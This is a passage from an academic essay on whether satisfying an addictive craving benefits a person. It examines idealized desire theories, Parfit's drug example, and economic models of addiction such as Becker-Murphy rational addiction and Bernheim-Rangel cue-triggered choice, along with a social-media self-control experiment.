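Some people's attachment to a drug may meet this standard. The heroin users who called the drug their "old lady" wanted it, felt loyal to it, and had organized their lives around it for over twenty years. If they also judged on reflection that it mattered, heroin was one of their values. It would still be a poor value to live by for most people in their position, because it interferes with their health, work and friendships. Parfit's drug wouldn't interfere with anything else the person cared about, so if someone came to love it in this way, Tiberius's theory would give little reason to deny that the morning injection was good for them.

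## Would a fully informed person still want the drug?

Idealized desire theories judge what is good for a person by what they would want if they were better informed or more reflective. This approach works well for desires that rest on mistakes, such as wanting a drug because one has heard only good things about it. But many people with addictions know very well what their drug does to them and crave it anyway.

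### Desires that end in disappointment

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples of how a person's actual desires can be a poor guide to their good. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage is doomed and won't do her any good. Someone else has no desire for pineapple but would benefit from it, because they would love it if they tried it.

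The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared disappointments like the marriage to Dead Sea apples, a legendary fruit that turns to ash when eaten. He suggested understanding "good" as what a person would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. On this view, what is good for someone on the whole is what they would now want if they foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences of every choice open to them. With such a forecast, the woman would no longer want to marry, and the other person would start to want pineapple.

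Someone might take cocaine at a party expecting bliss and feel only anxious. If they had foreseen this, they would not have wanted the cocaine, so on Sidgwick's formula getting it did them no good.

Someone who takes a drug only because they overestimate its reward will stop once their forecast is corrected. But a sensitized craving needn't depend on such a mistake. Incentive-sensitization theory holds that "wanting" can exceed the reward the brain predicts. If so, someone may forecast the reward correctly and take the drug anyway.

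Desire theorists also have other ways to deal with disappointment. In *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) argues that several objections to desire theories, including this one, lose their force given a better picture of human psychology. He claims that people have standing desires for certain feelings and that some desires are conjunctive, meaning they are for two or more things together. If the woman wants to be married and happy, for example, an unhappy marriage doesn't satisfy that desire. But these claims don't help with someone who wants a drug for its own sake and neither wants nor expects to enjoy it. They may also have a standing desire for pleasure, which the drug does nothing to satisfy, but getting the drug still satisfies their desire for it.

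### From Brandt's therapy to Railton's adviser

Richard Brandt developed Sidgwick's idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), where he proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without anyone praising, blaming or rewarding them. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. Brandt used the test to define rational desire, but defenders of an idealized theory can also use it to decide which desires count toward well-being.

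Brandt expected the test to weaken desires that came from typical mistakes, such as relying on false beliefs or generalizing from an unusual experience. Suppose a man avoids all dogs because one bit him when he was four. If he reminds himself whenever he meets a dog that dogs rarely bite, his aversion may fade.

The treatment might strengthen a sensitized craving instead of weakening it. Vividly imagining a drug can act as a cue that triggers "wanting", so someone who spends time every evening imagining exactly what heroin is like may crave it more. Picturing only the harms might strengthen their resolve, but the test requires vivid exposure to all the relevant facts, including what the drug is like. A craving that survives this exposure counts as rational under the test, whatever caused it.

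James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), counts a desire as informed if the person formed it by appreciating the nature of its object. The craving might fail this test even if it would pass Brandt's, because it comes from the drug's effect on dopamine rather than from an appreciation of what the drug is like.

Much depends on what "appreciating" involves. Someone who has smoked for thirty years knows the taste, the ritual and the effect of a cigarette better than almost anyone. If that knowledge isn't enough for appreciation, it is presumably because smoking has no good in it to appreciate. Shemmer (2011) explains in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that Griffin takes a similar view, on which it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. This excludes a craving for a worthless drug, but it gives up the idea that things are good for people because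 people want them.

Peter Railton's version, also from 1986, introduces an adviser who is the same person, but with full and vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances and no errors in reasoning. The actual person's good is what this adviser would want them to want or pursue if the adviser were taking their place.

Railton illustrates this with Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would upset his stomach. His fully informed self knows this and would want him to drink clear fluids. This informed self isn't dehydrated and may not want a drink at all, so we ask what he would want for Lonnie rather than for himself.

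Railton's approach gives a plausible answer for many people with addictions. A fully informed version of the person would know that the drug gives no pleasure and does great harm, and would probably want their actual self to stop wanting it. This is a second-order desire, but it is better informed than the same desire in an addict who may be confused or ashamed.

But Railton improves only the adviser's knowledge and reasoning. If the actual person's sensitized craving doesn't depend on a mistake, the adviser may have it too. The adviser could still want to be rid of the craving, as many addicted people do, but the adviser of Frankfurt's willing addict might be just as happy with the drug as the addict is.

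### Craving the drug with all the facts

Holton and Berridge describe the desire for an addictive drug as insulated from considerations that would normally undermine it, including knowledge of the harm another dose will do. Public Seminar's *Alone in a cage with cocaine* (2026) describes the puzzle of addiction as why people keep using a drug when the harm to them is evident and severe. Their continued use would be much less puzzling if ignorance fully explained it.

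If a craving survives full information, whether satisfying it counts as a benefit depends on how the theory uses informed desires. An idealized theory can be summative, meaning that it assesses each informed desire separately and adds up the results. Someone on Parfit's drug might understand everything about it but still have the morning craving and the weaker wish to be cured. Their informed desires are then the same as their actual ones, so this theory, like the simple one, implies that the drug makes them 7 units better off every day.

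A theorist could instead ask which life the informed person would prefer as a whole. That person would probably prefer the life without the drug, which seems the right answer. But the reader in Parfit's example already understands the offer and prefers not to become addicted, so requiring full information makes no difference. Parfit's global theory, which counts only preferences about a life as a whole, ignores the craving and so gives the same answer.

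Information can even strengthen the case for taking the drug. Heathwood's smoker resists his cravings for a month because he is afraid of cancer, then dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm. Heathwood suggests that if the man had known he would die anyway, he might have lost his desire not to smoke. His cravings would probably have remained, since they don't depend on any belief about cancer. An idealized theory could then imply, as Heathwood believes, that the man would have been better off smoking. It would imply this even if the cigarettes gave him no pleasure.

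Parfit points out that people who quote Sidgwick's informed-desire formula seldom notice that he went on to reject it. Sidgwick concluded that a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. On this view, someone might know all the facts and still want the wrong things.

To explain the problem, Parfit uses John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. The man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead, but he still prefers counting grass. A theory based on informed preferences implies that counting grass could be the better life for him. Parfit thinks a theory that gives the wrong answer about an imaginary case is still wrong, so it isn't an adequate defense to reply that no real person would have such a preference.

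Sensitized cravings weaken the reply further, since they suggest that some real people want something they know to be worthless. The grass counter is content with his choice, so a desire theorist can insist that nobody else should tell him how to live. Many addicted people, however, would be grateful if someone took their craving away.

### Does the adviser have to take the drug?

On Sidgwick's account, a fully informed person foresees the consequences of a choice emotionally as well as intellectually, so they must know what a drug feels like. Reading about heroin may not be enough. But if they have to take heroin to find out, the experience could change the desires they are supposed to use to judge it.

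A group of articles from the late 1980s and 1990s raised a general version of this difficulty. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) concluded that the full-information approach is unworkable. One of its examples was the first kiss. To choose between all the first kisses they might have had, a person would have to know what each would be like, but after the first few they could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anyone. Sobel writes that David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb shared his doubt that anyone could have a perfect forecast of every life open to them.

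In the kissing example, each experience makes it harder to know what the next would have been like. A drug can also give the ideal self a new desire. The ideal self might need to feel cravings to know what ten years of addiction are like, but taking heroin long enough to produce those cravings might also cause sensitization. The ideal self would then compare the addicted life with the sober one while craving heroin. Without taking heroin, the ideal self would compare the two lives without fully knowing the addicted one.

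One suggestion is that the ideal self lives through each life, forgets it before starting the next, and regains all the memories at the end. Forgetting might let the ideal self experience a first kiss with the innocence it requires, but it wouldn't undo sensitization, which isn't a memory. We would also have to reverse the sensitization, and then decide whether the ideal self should make the final judgment with the craving or without it.

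Another option is to give the ideal self a perfect imagination but no experience of the drug. Sobel notes that David Lewis required only accurate imagination, not knowledge of every fact. Someone might imagine exactly how a craving feels without having one, much as we can imagine thirst when we aren't thirsty. But it is unclear how complete this imagining could be. Feeling drawn to the drug is part of what a craving is like, and someone who imagined the craving without feeling drawn might miss that part.

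The difficulty is smaller for a single dose. Most people who try a drug don't become addicted, so the ideal self could probably learn what one evening on the drug is like without lasting effects. The difficulty is greatest for a life of addiction, which is what we most want the ideal self to judge.

### Why should the adviser's calm have authority?

We could stipulate that the adviser knows what the drug does but has no craving for it. The adviser would then want their actual self to stay away from the drug. This is the expected verdict, but the person with the craving could ask why they should accept it, since the adviser doesn't share the craving and might view the drug differently if they did.

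Rosati raised a general version of this question in 1995. Norlin's (1995) review of her article explains that a full-information account takes "What is good for me?" to mean roughly "What would my fully informed self have me pursue?", and that Rosati objects partly because a person's good must connect with what they care about. The fully informed self has had so many experiences that they may have become a very different person, with concerns the actual person doesn't share.

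The worry is greatest for people whose lives center on a drug. According to Public Seminar, identifying as an addict means having drug use among the defining features of one's life. Such a person may have only friends who use and may organize their days around getting the drug. An adviser without the craving and the attachment may lack much of what this person cares about, but an adviser who keeps them may recommend the drug.

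Another part of Rosati's argument is a problem for an adviser who keeps the person's current motives. Beaulieu (1997) explains in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that Rosati thinks full-information accounts can't properly deal with questions about what kind of person to be. They identify a person with their current system of motives, but a person's ideals may conflict with those motives. For example, a woman who cares about being a dependable mother may find that nearly everything she does in a day is aimed at getting heroin. If her adviser inherits only the motives that now drive her, the adviser may not speak for the ideal she most wants to live up to.

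Beaulieu replies by treating a person's ideals as part of their system of motives. This gives the woman's adviser a reason to care about her being a dependable mother. But it doesn't settle how much that ideal should count against the craving, which is also part of the system and may be stronger.

If an adviser believes, while the craving lasts, that the drug is wonderful, then the craving has distorted their judgment and disqualifies them. But an adviser who already knows that the drug gives no pleasure, and still wants it, hasn't got any fact about the drug wrong. We could say that they want it more than it deserves, but that requires a standard for how much a thing deserves to be wanted, which a desire theory was supposed to do without.

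### Why idealize at all?

Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005) raised a similar objection to every theory of this kind. Sobel explains it with Enoch's example of a watch. If we want to know the time, we have good reason to keep the watch's battery charged, because a watch that runs properly tracks the time more reliably. But if the time were simply whatever the watch showed, charging the battery wouldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, improving people's desires makes sense if those desires are evidence of what is good for them, but it is unclear what the improvement is for if things are good for people only because they want them.

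Enoch thinks that giving better answers than actualist theories is not enough to recommend idealized theories, since we could construct many theories that all gave the right answers. His objection seems especially strong if a theorist removes the adviser's craving only because the theory would otherwise imply that Parfit's drug is a benefit.

Enoch makes an exception for theorists who accept that people ordinarily treat value as independent of desire but propose to revise that way of thinking. They can appeal to the fact that people try to imagine their options fully before trusting their desires. Sobel points out that many idealizers, including Brandt, Lewis and Railton, see themselves as proposing such a revision, so the exception applies to many of the theorists Enoch criticizes.

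Sobel also gives a reason to idealize that he thinks Enoch missed. If someone wants something because they have a false picture of it, they want it as they imagine it, not as it is. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants a marriage she could never have with him. Learning more about what she wants makes her desire more truly a desire for that thing, and a desire theorist can value this without assuming that anything is good apart from desire.

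He compares this with finding out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best. We might have them rinse their mouth between tastes and make sure they are equally hungry each time. We don't need to know in advance which flavor should win, since the precautions are meant only to show what each flavor is really like for the taster.

This is a good answer to Enoch about ordinary mistakes, but it does little to justify removing the adviser's craving. The taste of toothpaste changes what the ice cream is like, which is a reason to rinse it away, but a sensitized craving can leave the pleasure of a drug unchanged. The person then pictures the drug accurately, and by Sobel's test they seem to crave the drug as it really is.

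A stricter test might exclude the addict's craving. Sobel writes that well-informed desires are responsive to the true nature of their objects. A desire can survive full information without responding to it. If a man would want the drug just as much whether or not it gave him pleasure, harmed him or had any effect at all, we might say that his craving doesn't respond to what the drug is like. But a hungry guest who learns that the cake contains peanuts, to which she is allergic, may also go on craving it as much as before. A theorist who required desires to respond to every important fact would have to exclude her appetite too, even though cake without peanuts would plainly do her some good.

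Sobel did not persuade Enoch, who replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* and again objected to theorists who let only some of a person's responses determine what is good. The challenge extends beyond idealizers. In a footnote to the 2005 article that Sobel quotes, Enoch raises it against Donald Hubin, who counts only intrinsic desires, and Robert Noggle, who gives priority to desires that people identify with. Endorsement theorists and Heathwood, who counts only genuine attractions, also need an answer.

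### Idealizing what it is to value something

Subjectivists hold that a person's good depends on attitudes such as desires or values, and Dorsey argues that they should idealize. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, explains that most idealizers replace a person's actual values with the ones they would have if they were informed and rational, while Dorsey keeps the actual values and idealizes the account of what valuing is. On Dorsey's account, valuing a thing means that one would believe it good for oneself if one's beliefs on the subject were coherent and one had fully considered what the thing might be like.

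Someone may believe that being a philosopher is good for them only because they expect it to bring fame and fortune. On Dorsey's view, they don't value being a philosopher if they would give up this belief once they had considered what the job is like. A recovering addict similarly desires a drug but doesn't value it, and Dorsey thinks that counting the drug as a benefit to the addict would alienate them from their own good.

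Dorsey's view excludes the craving even if the person still has it. The recovering addict can understand the drug perfectly and want it badly, but they don't believe it is good for them, so on this view it isn't. Unlike Railton, Dorsey doesn't have to decide whether the ideal self still craves the drug, as long as a craving doesn't change what people believe about their own good.

If Levy is right, a cue can make a person temporarily judge that they should take the drug, even though they judge the opposite at other times. The two judgments conflict, but the need for coherence doesn't determine which one the person should give up. Considering all the facts might settle the conflict if one judgment depends on forgetting something. If the person would still make both judgments, a desire-satisfaction theory needs some further reason to prefer the one the person makes when calm.

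Kelley objects that people can do well or badly whatever they believe about well-being. He imagines Felicity, a philosophy professor who becomes convinced in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She has a happy marriage, children who love her, successful work and close friends, and she dies painlessly at 85. Mallory holds the same belief and spends the rest of her life in a secret prison, where her captors torture her every day. If what is good or bad for people depends on their beliefs about it, nothing after graduate school was good for Felicity or bad for Mallory, and the two lives went equally well from then on. A theory that excludes the addict's craving by requiring a belief about well-being seems to exclude Felicity's happiness and Mallory's pain too.

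### Doing without the ideal self

Eden Lin argued in 2019 that subjectivists don't need to idealize, because they can handle cases like the pineapple in another way. On a view he calls Same World Subjectivism, whether a thing is good for a person depends on whether they favor it in the life in which they have it. The person who has never tasted pineapple doesn't want it now, but they love it in the life where they eat it. Subjectivists can therefore say that it is good for them in that life without appealing to what they would want if they were better informed.

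The same reasoning applies to many disappointments. In the life where the woman marries her sweetheart, she comes to dislike being married to him, and the marriage stops being good for her. If the man at the party dislikes the cocaine once he has taken it, it isn't good for him either. Heathwood also counts actual desires. He thinks idealized theories have problems that make them untenable, though in his 2019 paper he says so without arguing for it.

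If Lin is right, desire theorists can explain ordinary disappointment without idealizing, but a craving that persists when the drug arrives is as much a problem for his view as for one that idealizes. Someone living with Parfit's drug wants each injection and gets it. Counting the attitudes they have in that life again gives 7 units a day, unless the theorist adds a reason to exclude the craving, as Heathwood does by requiring genuine attraction.

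### Advice for someone already addicted

An adviser without a craving shouldn't always tell their actual self to refuse the drug. Railton's adviser has to consider the person's real circumstances, which for someone already addicted include how much refusing will hurt.

Suppose withdrawal from Parfit's drug causes 20 units of pain a day for 14 days, or 280 in all, and then ends the craving for good. Each day of addiction leaves the person 3 units worse off, because they wish to be cured. If the adviser gives no weight to satisfying the craving, withdrawal becomes worthwhile after about 94 days free of the drug (280 ÷ 3). The adviser would tell someone with decades to live to stop, and someone with a month to live to keep taking the drug. An adviser who counted satisfying the craving as a benefit of 10 units a day would never recommend withdrawal, however long the person had left, because each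 day on the drug would leave them 7 units better off.

Shemmer argues that what we could reasonably want ourselves to desire if we were fully informed doesn't match what we intuitively count as part of our well-being. One reason is that the fully informed self, acting as adviser, has to consider whether the actual person could rationally come to have the desire. Someone who has failed at four treatments may have good reason to think a fifth would be pointless. Their adviser knows that it would work and that they would love the life that followed. If nothing the adviser could tell them would make it reasonable for them to believe this, it might be unreasonable for the adviser to want them to want the treatment, even though it would be good for them.

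An adviser can also tell someone to take a drug this morning only to prevent pain, without thinking that satisfying the craving is good in itself. The adviser's choice between the injection and a pill that removes the morning's craving would show which reason they have. An adviser who had no craving and saw nothing else in the injection would be indifferent between the two. Another who understood everything equally well but still had the craving might choose the injection. They would agree on every fact about the drug, so more information wouldn't settle which of them to listen to.

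## What do an addicted person's choices reveal about their good?

Economists usually avoid having to choose between ideal advisers by looking at what the person actually buys. As Bernheim and Rangel (2005) explain in *Behavioral Public Economics*, standard welfare analysis infers what people want from what they choose, then judges a tax or a law by whether it gives them more of what they want. Someone with an addiction buys the drug again and again, often giving up a lot to get it, so this method seems to imply that the drug does them a great deal of good.

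### From choices to welfare

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an economist infers from a person's choices. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) defines a person as strictly preferring apples to bananas if they take apples when those are the only two options. Choices yield a ranking only if they are consistent. If someone takes apples over bananas, bananas over kiwis and kiwis over apples, none of the three fruits ranks highest. The usual test of consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that a person who picks one option when a second is available never picks the second and rejects the first on another occasion when both are available.

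A person who takes heroin whenever they can get it passes this test easily. To conclude that heroin is good for them, an economist needs further assumptions. Bernheim and Rangel list four: that people have coherent preferences, that these preferences are about whole courses of consumption over a lifetime, that people rank these courses the same way at all times and in all moods, and that they always choose what they most prefer.

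The third assumption allows tastes to vary. A person might choose five days of vacation now over ten days in three months when stressed, but choose the ten days when relaxed. The assumption does require that the relaxed person approve of the choice they would make under stress. Many people with addictions don't approve of what they do when they crave a drug, and some say they are making a mistake even as they take it.

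The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend the fourth assumption by denying that people have any interests apart from their choices to be mistaken about. In a passage that Bernheim and Rangel quote, they write that revealed preference theory "defines the interest of people to be what they do". On this definition, satisfying any behavioral desire, in Heathwood's sense, benefits a person even if its object doesn't appeal to them, so the man who compulsively turns on radios would benefit each time he did it.

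Few philosophers would accept this as a theory of well-being, but economists have a political reason to act as if it were true. If officials may overrule people's choices in the name of their true interests, they can condemn what people read, how they worship or whom they sleep with, as well as what they inject.

### Rational addiction

In 1988, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy showed how to describe addiction without giving up any of the four assumptions. In their theory, a person's well-being depends partly on how much of a drug they have used in the past. Past use can make them worse off, but it also makes using the drug now more valuable to them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, write a simple version of this as:

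$$u = \tfrac{\eta}{2}x^2 + \zeta x s + \varphi s + (\xi - p)x$$

Here x is the amount used today, s is the stock of past use, and p is the price. The negative number η makes each further unit worth less than the one before. The positive number ζ represents habit and makes today's use worth more when s is high. φ is the direct effect of past use on well-being, which is negative if the drug causes tolerance or illness, and ξ is the basic appeal of the drug. After each period the stock shrinks by some fraction, and today's use adds to it.

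Suppose η = −1, ζ = 0.5, φ = −3 and ξ − p = 2, and ignore future effects. The best amount to use is then 2 + 0.5s. A new user, with s = 0, takes 2 units and has a well-being of 2. Someone with a stock of 4 takes 4 units and has a well-being of −4, but would have −12 if they took none. They use twice as much as the new user and are worse off, yet taking 4 units is still their best option.

Unlike the simple desire theory in Parfit's case, this theory therefore doesn't imply that making someone addicted does them a favor. But it does imply that an addicted person who takes the drug is better off than if they had refused it. In the full model, the person also foresees all this before they start, so even becoming addicted is the best choice in their circumstances. A government can then help only by correcting misinformation or by taxing the harm that users do to other people.

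Some evidence supports Becker and Murphy. When smokers know that the price of cigarettes will rise, they cut down in advance, as people would if they understood that smoking today makes them want to smoke tomorrow. Some drug users enter detox with no intention of staying sober, because a break will make the next high stronger.

Even if people with habits choose perfectly rationally, the price they pay for something doesn't show what it is worth to them at the time. Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, makes this point about sugar and similar ingredients. Someone might pay $3 for a snack because they get $2 worth of enjoyment today and eating it will make tomorrow's snack worth $1 more to them. An economist who counts the whole $3 as today's benefit overstates it. If the snack makes tomorrow's less enjoyable, the price understates today's benefit. Auer tested the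 idea on households' breakfast cereal purchases and found that allowing for habits made some households' choices easier to explain as rational.

Other behavior is much harder to fit into the theory. Bernheim and Rangel report that in 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to, but only 4.7% managed more than three months. Relapse after withdrawal is especially puzzling, because a rational quitter has by then endured most of the hardship of stopping. Some people take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink, or check into locked clinics because they expect to crave a drug and don't want to be able to get it. In the standard theory, having more options never makes anyone worse off, so nobody should make sacrifices to have fewer.

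### When a cue makes the choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, propose that addicted people's drug use is often a mistake. Their model assumes that past drug use makes people sensitive to cues that trigger this mistake, and that people know about this sensitivity and try to manage it.

An earlier version, Bernheim and Rangel (2002), *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, sets out the model in full. A person starts each period at some level of addiction and in a "cold" mode, in which they consider all their options and foresee the consequences. They can go to a party where people use the drug, stay somewhere safer such as home or a support meeting, or pay to enter a clinic where they can't get the drug. Cues may then switch them into a "hot" mode, in which they always take the drug if they can get it. This switch is more likely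 at the party and tends to become more likely as the addiction deepens. Their addiction level rises by one if they take the drug and falls by one if they abstain.

Someone at level s who goes out intending to abstain can expect:

$$u + p\,b + \delta\big[(1-p)V_{s-1} + pV_{s+1}\big]$$

Here u is how good the period is without the drug, b is the immediate benefit of taking it, and p is the chance that a cue triggers the hot mode. V is the value of the person's future from their next level, which is either one lower or one higher, and δ is the discount factor on that value. In the cold mode, the person takes the drug only if b is greater than the discounted loss from being at the higher level instead of the lower one.

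Bernheim and Rangel assume that b is the same in both modes, so a cue changes what people do without changing what they prefer. Economists more often assume that cues change people's tastes, so that the drug really is worth more to them when they crave it. David Laibson built this assumption into a model of addiction.

Suppose a man goes out on ten evenings and buys a drug only on the three when he runs into a friend he used to take it with. Each use lowers his future well-being by 5 units. If the drug gives him 2 units of immediate benefit every evening, he is right to abstain on seven evenings and makes a mistake on the other three. But if meeting the friend raises the immediate benefit from 2 to 8, he makes the right choice on all ten.

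| | The cue triggers a mistake | The cue changes his tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate benefit of each use | 2 | 8 |
| Future cost of each use | 5 | 5 |
| Net effect of each use | −3 | +3 |
| Net effect of all three | −9 | +9 |

His purchases are the same in both columns, but a law that kept him from getting the drug would make him 9 units better off if he is making mistakes and 9 units worse off if his tastes change. An economist who saw only his purchases could not tell which case applied, but could learn more from what he does beforehand. If he knows he is making mistakes, he should be willing to give up as much as 9 units to put the drug out of reach for all ten evenings, whereas if his tastes change, he should give up nothing.

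Economists who agree that addicted people make mistakes can disagree about what would help them. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi assume that smokers always give the present too much weight but respond to prices, and they conclude that the tax on a pack of cigarettes should be at least a dollar higher than the harm to others would justify. Bernheim and Rangel think that people in the hot mode barely notice prices. A high tax would then mostly burden people who use the drug deliberately, and would make addicted people poorer without stopping them. Bernheim and Rangel favor measures that people can use to restrain themselves, such as laws that let gamblers ban themselves from casinos, or a rule that pharmacies fill prescriptions only the next day.

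### Four kinds of utility

Bernheim and Rangel, like Redish, think that drugs make the brain expect too much, whereas Berridge thinks a craving can exceed even what the brain expects. Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, explain the difference with four terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. Remembered utility is how good a person remembers something being, and predicted utility is how much they expect to like it next time. Decision utility is how much it weighs in their choice, and experienced utility is how much they like it when they get it.

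People usually choose what they expect to like, and then like it. When they don't, the reason is often a bad forecast. Someone who remembers a restaurant as better than it was will expect too much of it, choose it, and be disappointed. Berridge and Aldridge call this choice mistaken but not irrational, because the person chose what they expected to like best. They call a choice irrational only when its decision utility is higher than its predicted utility, meaning that the person pursues something more than their expected liking warrants.

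They argue that sensitization can cause this. When a person with a sensitized dopamine system encounters a drug cue, decision utility rises while predicted and experienced utility stay the same. In the earlier example of the pipe, decision utility rises to 12 while predicted utility stays at 4, and the person's purchase reveals the decision utility.

Berridge and Aldridge's human examples are patients who had electrodes in their brains and could stimulate themselves by pressing a button. In the 1960s, a young man known as B-19 pressed his button constantly and protested when doctors took it away. A woman in a later case stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and described erotic feelings mixed with anxiety and great thirst. Berridge and Aldridge found no record of either patient calling the sensation pleasant, but the report on B-19 lists "feelings of pleasure"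 among the effects. Nobody recorded what either patient expected from the next press, and Berridge and Aldridge acknowledge that the patients may have kept expecting a pleasure that never came.

Even if researchers could measure the gap between how much someone wants a thing and how much they expect to like it, the gap wouldn't show that they want it too much unless they were choosing purely for pleasure. When Freud refused painkillers, clear thought had a higher decision utility for him than any pleasure he could have predicted from it, and he doesn't seem irrational. Berridge and Aldridge avoid this problem by discussing only choices that people make purely for pleasure.

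Bernheim and Rangel rely on pleasure in a similar way. In the 2002 paper, they identify an addicted person's preferences with "liking", and treat "wanting" as part of the process that leads the person away from those preferences. A hedonist can accept this, but a desire theorist would need another reason to say that the person really prefers what they like.

### An experiment with phones

Some experiments compare people's choices in different states or at different times, without assuming that pleasure is the standard. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin describe one in which long-term heroin users said how much they would pay for a dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, at a set time in the future. The money and the drug were real. Users who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than users who were going without, although both were choosing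 for the same future situation. At least one group must have misjudged what the dose would be worth to them. Kőszegi and Rabin think it was the satisfied users, who didn't appreciate how strong their cravings would be. If experienced users make this mistake, a sixteen-year-old who has never been addicted may well make it too.

The largest study of this kind is about social media. Allcott and colleagues define addiction as a habit combined with a lack of self-control, a definition that covers phones as well as drugs. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

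The researchers randomly offered a quarter of the participants about $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. As one would expect of a habit, they still used the apps less than the others after the payments stopped, by 19 minutes a day for the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day for the three weeks after that.

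The researchers had announced the bonus three weeks before it began. Becker and Murphy's rational addict would have started cutting down immediately, to weaken the habit before the payments started. The participants cut down by 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account. They knew about the habit, since they correctly predicted that the bonus would go on affecting them after it ended, but they hardly acted on that knowledge.

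Separately, the researchers let 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the last weeks of the study. They used the apps 22 minutes a day less than people without limits, and on average would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

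In the researchers' model, a person deciding in advance values the apps according to the formula for u, but when the time comes they choose as if each unit were worth an extra amount, γ, which represents temptation. In Becker and Murphy's theory, γ is zero. The researchers estimate that without temptation people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction. This is more than the effect of the limits because temptation also strengthens the habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's policy brief *Digital addiction*, published in June 2026, puts the figure at about one-third, but it uses the same 2020 experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

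The researchers note that the participants had volunteered, that the study took place early in the pandemic, and that the surveys encouraged people to set limits matching the screen time they said was ideal. More important for well-being, the 31% measures how far people depart from their own plans, not how much they enjoy their screen time. People in the bonus group said they could concentrate better and were less distracted, but they showed no statistically significant change in happiness, satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Their plans may still have been wiser than their choices in the moment, but there is little evidence that following them made people feel better.

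### Does this require a standard from outside choice?

Gul and Pesendorfer can explain why people want limits without supposing that anyone makes a mistake, since people may dislike being tempted. If a man keeps candy out of the house because he finds it unpleasant to resist, then eating it is still his best choice once it is there. By adding preferences of this kind, an economist can make any set of choices look rational. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can never disprove the claim that people prefer what they choose. Anyone who says that an addicted person chooses badly must therefore base that judgment on something besides the choices, and defenders of revealed preference suspect that it is based on the economist's own values.

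Kőszegi and Rabin reply that defenders of revealed preference need outside assumptions too. They imagine someone who always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were the only option. No choice this person made could reveal that, because they prefer to have no choice. Economists rule this out by common sense. In a more realistic case, someone would be better off in a house without candy but never removes it, because that would mean admitting they are too weak to resist. An economist who infers from this behavior that the person is content is also relying on an assumption about what makes people happy.

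This shows that everyone needs such assumptions, but not which ones to make. One suggestion is to infer them from the person's own conduct. Someone who pays to be kept away from a drug has judged their later choices to be bad, so an economist who accepts that judgment isn't imposing an outside standard. This is close to Frankfurt's idea of wanting a desire not to move one to act, with the advantage that people spend money to act on the wish.

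But the same person locks the drug away and later breaks the lock, and both acts are choices. We need a reason to trust plans over impulses before we can say that only the first choice reveals what is good for them. Shame can distort second-order desires, and it can also lead people to pay for restraint they would be better off without.

People also restrain themselves in ways that are easy to misread. *Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (Dong, 2025) models someone who gives the present too much weight and whose past use of a drug makes them want it more. Heavy past use leaves them trapped, but someone who has used only a little can escape by adopting a rule under which one small lapse leads to a full relapse. For a drinker, the prospect of that relapse deters the first drink. An economist who saw only the weeks of drinking after a lapse might conclude that this person badly wanted to drink,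 when the drinking was part of a rule for staying sober.

Bernheim and Rangel propose a more general approach, called selectively revealed preference, in which economists still infer what people want from what they choose but leave out choices that a faulty process produced. For example, American visitors to London often look only to the left before stepping into the road. It is much more plausible that they want to cross safely and look the wrong way out of habit than that they strongly prefer looking left or enjoy getting hurt. We would have to conclude the latter if we took their choices to reveal their preferences. To identify such cases, economists need evidence about memory, attention and forecasting as well as choice. *A foundation for cue triggered behavior* develops a later model of how cues affect choice and likewise tests it by combining choices with other data.

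In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel added a rule for ranking options when people choose inconsistently. One option ranks above another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Schenone notes that this ranking need not be transitive but still identifies best options. The rule can't rank the drug against abstaining for the man who buys it on three evenings out of ten, because he sometimes chooses each. It ranks abstaining higher only if we first leave out the three evenings on which he met his friend, since he abstains on all the others.

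With the pedestrian, that decision is easy because the goal is obvious and anyone pulled back from a truck would be grateful. With the drug, Bernheim and Rangel rely mainly on the claim that the brain has come to forecast more pleasure than the drug gives, which makes pleasure the standard again. They also offer an argument that doesn't mention pleasure, for cases in which a person's preferences change during a craving. If we weight each set of preferences by how much of the time the person has it, the calm preferences get nearly all the weight when cravings are very brief. This works for someone who relapses a few times a year, but the same rule would favor the craving if someone craved a drug through most of their waking day.

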